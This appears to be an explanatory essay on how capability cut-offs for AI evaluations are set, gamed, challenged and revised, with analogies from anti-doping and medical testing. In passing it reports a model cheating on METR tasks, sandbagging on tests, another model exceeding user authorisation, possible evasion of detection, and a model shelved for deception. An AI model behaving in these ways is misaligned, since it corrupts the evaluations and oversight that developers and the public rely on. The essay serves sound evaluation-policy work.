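With a cut-off of 40 hours, about a working week, Sol would pass under METR's usual rule and fail under either of the other two. Its rank also depends on the rule. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whereas 270 hours would put it far ahead.

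All three rules are defensible. A model that copies the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task. But finding a hidden answer also takes skill, and a regulator may worry more about that skill than about ordinary programming. Discarding the attempts avoids the choice, but it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

These measurements are imprecise even without cheating. For an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes.

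The 50% in the definition is also a choice. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the AI security company Irregular, proposes plotting a model's success rate against task difficulty and finding the difficulty at which the rate falls to a preset level, such as 10%. Irregular concedes that a single number loses information, but argues that decision-makers often need one. A level as low as 10% makes sense for attacks that someone can retry, because a model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

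Anthropic faced a similar choice in 2025, when it tested Claude Opus 4 on questions about unusual biological engineering. The model's average score was 0.45, but taking the best of 30 answers to each question raised it to 0.81. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker wouldn't know which answer was right. That reasoning works well when answers are hard to check, but poorly for computer programs, because an attacker can run them to see whether they work.

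### The software around the model

A *harness* is the software that connects a model to a test and determines what it can remember and which tools it has. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs AI benchmarks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives twelve scores for the one model:

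| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A cut-off of 80% would pass Astra at every setting with one harness and flag it at every setting with the other. More reasoning doesn't always raise the score, since Astra scored higher on the Standard harness with no reasoning effort than with a little.

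Comparing AI scores without checking the harness can lead to the wrong conclusion. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, examines a widely repeated comparison between 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores came from different harnesses. Sol's came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's best score was 62.7%. TNW had earlier made the same mistake.

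ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with features its developer designed for it. The Provider Adapter result matters more for a release decision, because users and attackers will have those features. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on industry practice, similarly recommends testing what different attackers, including those able to remove a model's safety restrictions, could get out of the model under favorable conditions.

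A developer's incentive to look for better settings depends on whether a high score helps it. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* objected that the official harness understated what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. A company has good reason to raise that objection when a high score is good publicity, but much less reason to ask whether better settings would raise the result when a low score would let it avoid safeguards and delay.

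### Faulty questions

A benchmark can also contain questions whose tests reject correct answers. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, has 500 problems from real open-source projects, and a computer marks each solution by running tests on the changed code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed. In 59.4% of them, the tests or instructions were so flawed that even an excellent programmer would struggle to pass. One test required a function with a particular name that wasn't in the instructions.

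About 82 problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 16% of the set, may fail correct solutions, so a model that solved every problem properly might score only 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had put the error rate at 5–10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, but now labels the benchmark "Flawed" there. When it improved its own harness in February 2026, the models' scores rose significantly although the models hadn't changed.

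Another fault inflates scores. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts, which means they were in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in one case by using information about a later version of the software.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only 70% are sound, at least 10 percentage points of that score must come from broken tasks, even if the models solved every sound one.

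OpenAI acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case for a model's safety, and developers use these benchmarks in safety tests. In 2025, Anthropic used 42 of the harder SWE-bench Verified problems to check whether its models could do several hours of an engineer's work. The cut-off was a pass rate above 50%, and Claude Opus 4 stayed below it, solving 16.6 problems on average. If 59.4% of those 42 problems were also faulty, only about 17 would be sound, and a model that solved all 17 would still be below the cut-off. Anthropic and OpenAI selected their problems differently, so the real share may be lower. But if enough problems are faulty, any model that hasn't seen the answers will score below the cut-off, however capable it is.

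*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) argues more broadly that faults at successive stages of a test compound. Suppose a test loses 30% of its validity through badly chosen tasks, 20% through unrealistic simulated users and 25% through marking errors. At most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, is left. Caban offers this as a rule of thumb, not a theorem, and couldn't measure the marking stage for any of the benchmarks he applied it to. Individual faults can be large, though. In one benchmark he cites, software agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks.

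Caban proposes that scores used to decide on deployment should reach at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between markers (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). That is a sensible minimum, but markers can agree perfectly even when the question is bad.

### Models that score low on purpose

Models can also recognise a test and do worse on it than they could, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, a refusal to answer, or deliberate underperformance. METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about the evaluation environment. A model has to recognise a test before it can underperform on it selectively, but METR's observation doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol held back.

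Suppose that, in the invented population of 1,000 models, one hazardous model in ten scores like a typical harmless one. Sensitivity at a cut-off of 60 then falls from 84% to 77%. To get back to 84%, a regulator would have to lower the cut-off to about 57, which would flag about 236 harmless models instead of 151. Adding questions to the evaluation wouldn't solve this, because these hazardous models would underperform on the new questions too.

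Tests of behaviour are open to a similar doubt. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* page describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what its user authorised. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI presents this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it acts more as its developers and users intend. But METR had found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. METR wrote that if a later model misbehaved much less, it might worry that the model had learned to evade detection, which could also explain Astra's score of 0%.

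### Whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory

Even a stable and honest score may be a poor measure of harm. Leading models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, but these benchmarks don't test whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory. An *uplift trial* measures this by comparing people who have an AI model with people who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. In one, 77 people could use the internet and leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together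 stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff assessing the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect, and even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the chance of a statistically significant result would have been only about 36%. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it.

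Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

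A regulator could reasonably choose any of several cut-offs for uplift inside that interval. The values in the last column of the table are based on the assumption that the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which closely reproduces the 85.5% chance of some benefit that Hong and colleagues report.

| Cut-off for uplift | Inside the interval? | Chance that the true uplift is higher |
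|---|---|---|
| 1 (any benefit) | Yes | about 85% |
| 1.5 | Yes | about 41% |
| 2 | Yes | about 13% |
| 2.8 | No | about 1.5% |
| 5 | No | under 0.1% |

The trial therefore doesn't show whether the models exceed a cut-off of 1.5 or 2, although it is fairly strong evidence that they stay below 2.8. Under the cost rule, a 13% chance of exceeding a cut-off of 2 would justify safeguards if a miss were more than about seven times as bad as a false alarm. Many people would consider a miss worse than that if the harm were catastrophic.

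A cut-off for one task doesn't translate directly into a cut-off for a whole attack. If AI made success 1.42 times as likely at each of three independent steps, it would make completing all three 2.9 times as likely. There was no sign of such compounding in the trial. The same statistical model estimated an uplift of 1.32 for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons strong benchmark scores didn't lead to success in the laboratory. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong. Some of the skills may also be easier to learn by watching, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

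The trial, which ended in August 2025, may understate the danger from newer models or from people who are better at using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. The trial may also overstate what beginners could do on their own, because the organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large developers, helped to fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over its design.

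Trials like this are too slow and expensive to run for every model. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found that, of seven developers, only Anthropic had reported such a trial by July 2025.

### A score below the line that didn't clear the model

Anthropic ran the trial as part of its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, described in their 2025 system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards. Most of these were *rule-out* tests. If a model scores below the cut-off, Anthropic concludes that it lacks the ability being tested. A score above the cut-off means only that the ability can't be ruled out. *Rule-in* tests, which are meant to confirm the ability, have higher cut-offs and are harder to run because they usually need human participants.

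A rule-out test is safe only if hazardous models almost never score low. Weak harnesses, deliberate underperformance, and faulty questions that are scored wrong even when answered correctly all lower scores, which makes the test more likely to clear a hazardous model.

Anthropic had to decide whether Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 each needed "ASL-3" protections, the stricter safeguards it requires for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. People with only the internet scored 25% on average, those with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4.

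Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53, below the lower cut-off. But Anthropic decided this was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 protections, and released the model with them. It released Sonnet 4 without them.

The trial's small size supports that caution. Anthropic reports a margin of plus or minus 13 points on the averages for the internet-only and Opus 4 groups, and 11 points for the Sonnet 4 group. If these margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the uplift could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6 for Opus 4 and from 1.2 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4, so only the Opus 4 range includes 2.8. If they are 95% intervals for the averages, both ranges include it. The result would also have been reversed if the internet-only group had averaged 22%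 instead of 25%, because the uplift for Opus 4 would then have been 2.9.

The trial couldn't have shown an uplift of 5, the upper cut-off. People without AI scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone with AI would have meant an uplift of only 4. Anthropic also mentions a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but if that means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was impossible too, because the largest possible gain was 75. The trial could therefore only clear a model or leave it in doubt.

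Anthropic's other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% would clear a model and one above 80% would count as evidence for ASL-3. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other, while Sonnet 4 fell between the cut-offs on both. On questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17 of 33, below Anthropic's cut-off of 27. Deloitte's experts, who had no numerical cut-off, reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in some parts of the process but still made critical errors. Anthropic reached its decision by weighing several tests rather than relying on a single score.

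### How developers decided in 2026

METR's verdict on GPT-5.6 Sol also came from judgement. It considered none of its three time horizons a robust measurement and relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol wasn't significantly more capable than the best existing models and didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. In the cost rule's terms, METR used the odds before the test. That is reasonable as long as progress stays close to the trend, but it would work worst for a model far above the trend.

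Developers can also compare a new model with one they have already assessed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already released and judged to pose very low alignment risk. The comparison takes little work, but it carries over any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5. A model that is no more capable overall could also still be more capable in one dangerous field.

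Anthropic later found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1, one of its capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Neither threshold is a number, so this finding also required judgement.

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is a clear example of safeguards coming before a firm finding. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) cited internal evaluations "in addition to expert assessments" as its grounds for not ruling out critical cyber capabilities. Axios reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still called the evidence preliminary.

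After more tests, OpenAI announced on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. According to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*, the company relied on public and private benchmarks and on experts. Astra scored 100% on one benchmark, ExploitBench. A perfect score shows that the model's ability exceeds what the test can measure, but not by how much, so OpenAI needed other evidence for its decision.

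Two days later, OpenAI released Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as both the company's first Critical model and the most capable it has ever broadly deployed. Reaching the threshold brought extra protections but did not prevent the model's release. Those protections have cut-offs too, and their false alarms burden people who did nothing wrong. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the protections may mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt work unrelated to security. When an action is flagged, ChatGPT users may have to review it, while for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops.

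OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its deceptive and unauthorised behaviour in tests, but gave no figure for the "bar" the model had missed. A developer can put filters and access limits around a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra, but such safeguards are harder to build around a model that may try to get past them. This is a good reason for behaviour to stop a release even when capability didn't.

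### Two readings of the same discretion

In these cases, developers and evaluators treated scores as evidence and then used their judgement. On one view, this corrects for a poor marker. Under a strict cut-off of 2.8, Claude Opus 4 would have passed the uplift trial, though a slightly different group of participants could have reversed the result. A strict rule would also have forced METR to choose one of three time horizons it didn't trust. Judgement made the developers more cautious with Opus 4, Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, at some commercial cost.

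The other view is that discretion lets someone with a stake in the outcome change the standard. Both Claude 4 models exceeded Anthropic's cut-off on a data-cleaning task meant to rule out the ability to do several hours of software work unaided. Anthropic declared the test "saturated" and no longer valid for that purpose. It also called a virology test saturated, because an earlier model had already beaten the experts' average. This is defensible, since exceeding a rule-out cut-off doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, and a cut-off that every new model exceeds can't be used to distinguish between them. But if a developer counts a test only when its models score low, the test can never block a release.

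Provisional decisions are also hard for outsiders to challenge. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the protections for Opus 4 as a "precautionary and provisional action". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* couldn't tell how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had. The difference may not affect a model's initial safeguards, but it matters if the company later wants to remove them, because the company never stated that the model had crossed the threshold.

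The public record supports the first view, but it is a biased sample. Companies announce that they have delayed a model or added safeguards, while a decision to release a borderline model may never become public. Outside evaluators can't fully correct for this bias. OpenAI had the right to review METR's report and could have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information. METR says it didn't change its conclusions in response to the review, but it warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

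One compromise would let a developer apply more safeguards than its score requires whenever it liked, but require approval from outside reviewers to apply fewer. The developer would also have to replace a saturated test before testing the next model, so that it couldn't drop a test because of the result. But a faulty test could hold back a harmless model until the reviewers acted. The reviewers would also need far more access than they have now. METR says that checking whether models are learning to evade monitoring takes deep access to a developer's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release doesn't provide.

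## How cut-offs are challenged and revised

Outside reviewers can check whether a developer applied its cut-off correctly, but the cut-off itself may be poorly justified or out of date. Someone then needs the right to challenge it, and someone needs the power to change it. In one unusually well-documented case from sport, a skier got his doping ban overturned although the judges saw many signs that he had doped.

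### The growth-hormone limits in the Veerpalu case

Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier and Olympic champion, tested positive for synthetic growth hormone in early 2011. The International Ski Federation banned him for three years, and he appealed.

The amount of growth hormone in a person's blood can vary 500-fold within a day, so a limit on the total would be useless. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) instead uses a ratio between the hormone's molecular forms. Natural growth hormone is a mixture of several forms in fairly stable proportions, but the synthetic drug contains only one of them, so an injection raises that form's share. Laboratories measure the ratio with two kits that use different antibodies. A positive finding requires a ratio above the limit on both kits, in the athlete's first sample (A) and in the backup sample (B) if a laboratory tests it.

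| | Kit 1 | Kit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for men, 2010 | 1.81 | 1.68 |
| Veerpalu, A sample | 2.62 | 3.07 |
| Veerpalu, B sample | 2.73 | 2.00 |
| Limit for men, 2014 | 1.81 | 1.87 |

WADA had aimed for a specificity of 99.99%, so only one clean athlete in 10,000 should exceed a limit. In *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu vs International Ski Federation* (2013), the Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted that the test was reliable and dismissed the complaint that the scientists who developed it had a financial interest in the kits. But the federation had to prove every part of the method to the judges' "comfortable satisfaction", a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". The judges found three faults in how WADA had set the limits.

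One problem with WADA's limits was the small number of athletes behind them. The original study had 300 samples, but many contained too little hormone to use. African athletes also tended to have higher ratios than white athletes, so WADA couldn't combine the two groups. It based the limits on the African group because that gave higher limits, which protected clean athletes. But this left only 45 men for kit 1 and 48 for kit 2.

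A group of 45 will almost never include a one-in-10,000 reading, so WADA had to fit a curve to ordinary readings and extend it far beyond them. Even if the curve has the right shape (here, a bell curve for the logarithm of the ratio), the estimated limit has a standard error of about

√( (1 + z²/2) / n )

standard deviations, where n is the number of readings and z is how many standard deviations above the mean the limit should be. For a specificity of 99.99%, z is 3.72, and with 45 readings the standard error is 0.42. Two standard errors either way mean that the real rate of false positives on one kit could be anything from about 1 in 500 to 1 in 400,000. Requiring both kits to agree lowers the risk, but by how much depends on how often the same clean athlete has a high reading on both.

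The judges also objected to the changing account of which curve WADA had used. The federation's witnesses first told them WADA had used a lognormal distribution throughout. After two rounds of written questions, the federation said WADA had switched to a gamma distribution for its two follow-up studies because the lognormal didn't fit the new data.

The choice of curve matters because two curves can agree closely where there are data and diverge at the limit. If clean athletes' ratios average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the level that 5% of them exceed is about 1.16 on both a gamma and a lognormal curve. The level that one in 10,000 exceeds is 1.77 on the gamma curve and 1.94 on the lognormal. According to the ruling, WADA's later data would apparently have given significantly higher limits if it had kept the lognormal. The judges accepted that the lognormal fitted badly, but didn't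 think a study using a different curve confirmed the original limits.

The remaining fault was that WADA had left some samples out of its studies without explaining each exclusion well enough for anyone to check. Wrongly excluding a clean athlete with a naturally high ratio as a suspected doper lowers the limit, so similar athletes may test positive, while including real dopers raises it and lets others escape detection. The judges recommended that future studies record every exclusion and its reason. METR similarly had to decide whether to discard the runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, but it published the result of each option.

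The Court overturned the ban in March 2013 without finding that the limits were wrong. It said better studies might confirm, raise or lower them.

### What the World Anti-Doping Agency did next

Owen's *Human growth hormone testing poised to resume* reports that routine testing stopped for more than a year. WADA commissioned two independent teams of statisticians, in Montreal and Paris, to reset the limits. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *CAS 2014/A/3488 World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Juha Lallukka* (2014) describes their work. They used 21,943 samples, including 5,092 from men on kit 2. They excluded nine athletes who had admitted doping or accepted a ban, kept three men who were contesting their results, and put the study through peer review. With 5,092 readings, the formula above narrows the range for the false-positive rate to between about 1 in 7,000 and 1 in 14,000, provided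 the curve is right.

The men's limit for kit 1 stayed at 1.81, and the limit for kit 2 rose from 1.68 to 1.87. Veerpalu was right that the old limit for kit 2 was too low, but all four of his readings were above the new limits too. Cyclingnews' *WADA asks for retrospective human growth hormone testing* reported that WADA also asked anti-doping bodies to test blood they had stored for this purpose.

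The new study was decisive in the case of Juha Lallukka, a Finnish skier whose readings in 2011 ranged from 2.65 to 3.74. Finnish tribunals had cleared him because of the Veerpalu ruling, and WADA appealed. Lallukka argued that limits from 2014 couldn't apply to a sample from 2011. The Court replied that the limits are evidence of doping, not rules that define it, so the ban on retroactive rules didn't apply. It banned him for two years, minus the 602 days he had already spent suspended. It let him keep his results from periods when he was free to compete, partly because WADA couldn't document its answer to the Veerpalu ruling until June 2014.

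Diathesopoulou warns in *From Veerpalu to Lalluka* that if a limit is only evidence, judges could rely on experts to convict an athlete whose ratio is below it. Treating limits this way makes a faulty number easier to correct, but athletes lose some of the advance notice that is the main attraction of a fixed limit.

WADA's 2015 code also made later challenges harder. If WADA has approved a limit after consulting scientists and the limit has passed peer review, judges must presume it is valid unless the athlete proves otherwise. Diathesopoulou doubts that an athlete without WADA's laboratories and money could do so. A developer rebutting the EU's compute presumption also bears the burden of proof, but it usually has far more data about its own model than the regulator, so the burden can be fair to a large AI company even though a similar one is nearly impossible for an individual to meet.

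People who challenge a cut-off are usually people it has flagged, so appeals tend to move it towards flagging fewer cases. A clean athlete has reason to contest a limit that is too low, but the rivals of an undetected doper don't know there is anything to contest. Sport partly corrects for this by letting WADA appeal against acquittals, as it did with Lallukka. In AI, the developer of a wrongly flagged model can contest the result, but people whom a wrongly cleared model might harm seldom can. Giving an independent scientific body the right to challenge a pass would make the system more balanced.

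### A cut-off in a new population

A carefully set cut-off can still fail when doctors or evaluators use it on different people or models. One blood test for Alzheimer's disease uses the ratio of p-tau217 to Aβ42, a form of amyloid. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it with two cut-offs and an undecided band between them. Practical Neurology's *Accuracy of FDA-Cleared Alzheimer’s Blood Test Evaluated in a Real-World Cohort* (2025) reports how those cut-offs compared with others the researchers had set in-house. The two groups studied were 101 people from research programmes in Wisconsin and 252 people at a specialist memory clinic.

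| Group | Cut-offs | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | FDA-cleared | 99% | 85% | 95% |
| Research | In-house | 88% | 96% | 91% |
| Clinic | FDA-cleared | 100% | 23% | 77% |
| Clinic | In-house | 100% | 79% | 94% |

In the clinic, the FDA-cleared cut-offs detected everyone with amyloid but correctly ruled it out in fewer than a quarter of the people without it. The in-house cut-offs did much better at ruling it out, but in the research group they missed 12% of people with amyloid, compared with 1% for the FDA-cleared ones.

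The drop in specificity must come from the people without amyloid or from the way their blood was measured, because specificity doesn't depend on the base rate. The base rate was also similar, since the accuracy figures imply that roughly 70% of the people in each group had amyloid. If the ratios of people without amyloid follow a bell curve, a specificity of 85% puts the limit one standard deviation above their average, while 23% puts it about 0.7 below.

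Practical Neurology doesn't report how many results fell in the undecided band. If the researchers counted those as errors, some of the patients who weren't cleared would only have needed another test. The figures also come from a conference presentation, and only about 75 people in the clinic group had no amyloid. Even so, a gap between 23% and 79% in the same patients is too large to dismiss.

One possible cause is *case mix*, the kinds of people in each group. Patients without amyloid at a specialist clinic have some other reason for their symptoms, and they may be older or have other illnesses that affect the ratio. The effect of age is well understood for growth hormone, which the body makes about 14% less of with each decade of adult life. WADA's other growth-hormone test, the GH-2000 score, combines the levels of two substances in the blood that rise when someone takes the hormone.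 *Statistical methodology for age-adjustment of the GH-2000 score detecting growth hormone misuse* explains that this score would put younger athletes at a disadvantage without a correction for age.

Laboratory differences are another possible cause. WADA has approved three methods for measuring one of the substances in the GH-2000 score and two for the other. According to *A correction to the age-adjustment of the GH-2000 score*, these methods don't give identical results, so the limit depends on which pair a laboratory uses. The limits have also changed over time, partly because manufacturers stopped making the original tests.

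In AI evaluation, the harness corresponds to the laboratory method. A cut-off set with one harness may be meaningless with another, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on the puzzle games showed. A regulator could approve several harnesses, but each would need its own cut-off.

Case mix changes whenever developers release a new kind of model. Suppose that, in the invented population, a new generation of harmless models scores 10 points higher because developers trained them on more textbooks, while hazardous models' scores stay the same. The cut-off of 60 would then flag half of the harmless models, 475 instead of 151. Raising it to 70 would restore the old specificity, but sensitivity would fall from 84% to 50%. The test would be weaker because the separation would have halved from 2 to 1.

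It therefore makes sense to check a cut-off on local cases before relying on it, as the researchers did at the memory clinic. But a company that recalibrates a cut-off on its own models could use the change to dismiss almost any flag. Evaluators can guard against that by setting the recalibration method in advance and publishing the data.

### Three ways to revise a line

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act calls the compute cut-off of 10^25 operations an "initial threshold" and says it should change with technology. It also calls for adding benchmarks, and for the AI Office to consult scientists, industry and civil society. The Commission can amend the number, which was still 10^25 in July 2026. The recital gives reasons for a revision but no timetable or formula, so a developer can't predict when the cut-off will change or by how much.

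For the proposed benchmark composite, Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks, the cut-off and the test instructions every six months. They would drop a benchmark once the three best models are within one percentage point of its ceiling. They would move the cut-off so that it still separates the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest of the rest.

Changing the reference model could remove a model from the class even if that model stayed the same. In the worked example, replacing GPT-4o with o1-preview as the reference would remove seven of the nine models. A developer whose model scores just above the cut-off might delay its release until the next update to the cut-off.

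Frequent revision also makes scores from different periods hard to compare. Replacing a benchmark changes the weights, so a composite score of 1 may reflect different abilities in January and July. Evaluators could run some older models on both versions to work out how the two scales correspond, much as exam boards compare scales when they replace a paper.

Developers can revise their own frameworks at any time. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for deciding which safeguards its models need. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

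This changed the consequence of exceeding a threshold rather than the threshold itself, but removing a penalty can let through as many models as raising the limit. A company can reasonably argue that pausing alone achieves little if a less careful rival takes the lead. But a pledge made in advance is meant to hold when keeping it becomes difficult, and competition is the most predictable reason for wanting to break it.

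WADA had to convince judges that its new limits were sound, but a company can revise a voluntary policy without anyone else's agreement. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders can verify and that allow for uncertainty. They agreed that thresholds need a justification, but did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold.

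### The most advanced models and the dangerous ones

How often a cut-off needs revising, and in which direction, depends on whether it is relative or absolute. A relative cut-off picks out the most advanced models, while an absolute one picks out any model that can cause a given harm, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, however many other models can do the same.

Recital 111 gives two examples of changes that could justify moving the EU's line, possibly in opposite directions. Better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous ability with less computing, which is a reason to lower an absolute line. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise a relative line, because more developers can then afford large training runs.

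Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves each year, while the largest training run grows fourfold. If both cut-offs start at 10^25, then after three years an absolute cut-off, which tracks the ability, should have fallen to about 1.3 × 10^24, and a relative cut-off, which tracks the largest run, should have risen to 6.4 × 10^26. They would differ by a factor of about 500, so no single number could serve as both.

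The best argument for a relative line is that a model adds little risk once stronger ones are freely available, because attackers can use those instead. A relative line also keeps the number of models it covers small enough for regulators to examine properly. But the first argument fails if the stronger models have good safeguards and the older one doesn't, because attackers will then choose the older one. A model that could help start an epidemic when it was released can still do so after better models come out.

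Absolute lines go out of date too, though more slowly. Software companies fix security flaws, and firms that sell DNA can screen their orders, so an attacker may need more help than before. New tools can make an old model more useful to an attacker. A regulator should revise an absolute line when there is new evidence about attacks and defences, not just because the best models have improved.

It is safer to keep two separate cut-offs, one relative and one absolute. The relative cut-off would determine which models get the closest study, and would move on a schedule. The absolute cut-off would determine which safeguards a model needs, and a model would leave that class only if someone showed that it could no longer cause the harm.

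### What a reviewable cut-off has to publish

Veerpalu won because WADA couldn't show how it had reached its numbers. Outsiders can review a cut-off only if seven things are public. The cases in sport, medicine, law and AI show what can go wrong when one of them is missing or inadequate.

| What to publish | A failure it would help to prevent |
|---|---|
| The target condition | One EU compute line has to identify both the most advanced models and those that need a closer look |
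| The validation data, including exclusions and test conditions | WADA based a one-in-10,000 limit on 45 men and couldn't account for all the samples it left out |
| Error rates for each population, with the undecided share | Cut-offs with 85% specificity in a research group had 23% in a clinic |
| The cost judgement | Youden's index made a missed patient three times as bad as a false alarm in one group and a third as bad in another |
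| The margin for measurement error | Florida refused to hear other evidence from a prisoner who scored 71, one point above its limit |
| The route of appeal, with deadlines for both sides | The EU gives a developer two weeks to notify but sets no deadline for the Commission's answer |
| The date of the next review | Doctors used a PSA cut-off of 4 for years without knowing how many cancers it missed |

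To reduce the risk that publishing all this helps people cheat, the regulator can keep the test itself private. The scientists who developed the growth-hormone test produce the kits, and only WADA-accredited laboratories can get them, so that dopers can't study them. The judges in the Veerpalu case accepted this, but they objected to secrecy about how WADA had calculated the limits. AI evaluators could similarly keep their questions private, so that developers can't train on them, and still publish how they chose the cut-off.

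Error rates will be the hardest item to supply for AI, and a regulator that doesn't have them should state that openly.
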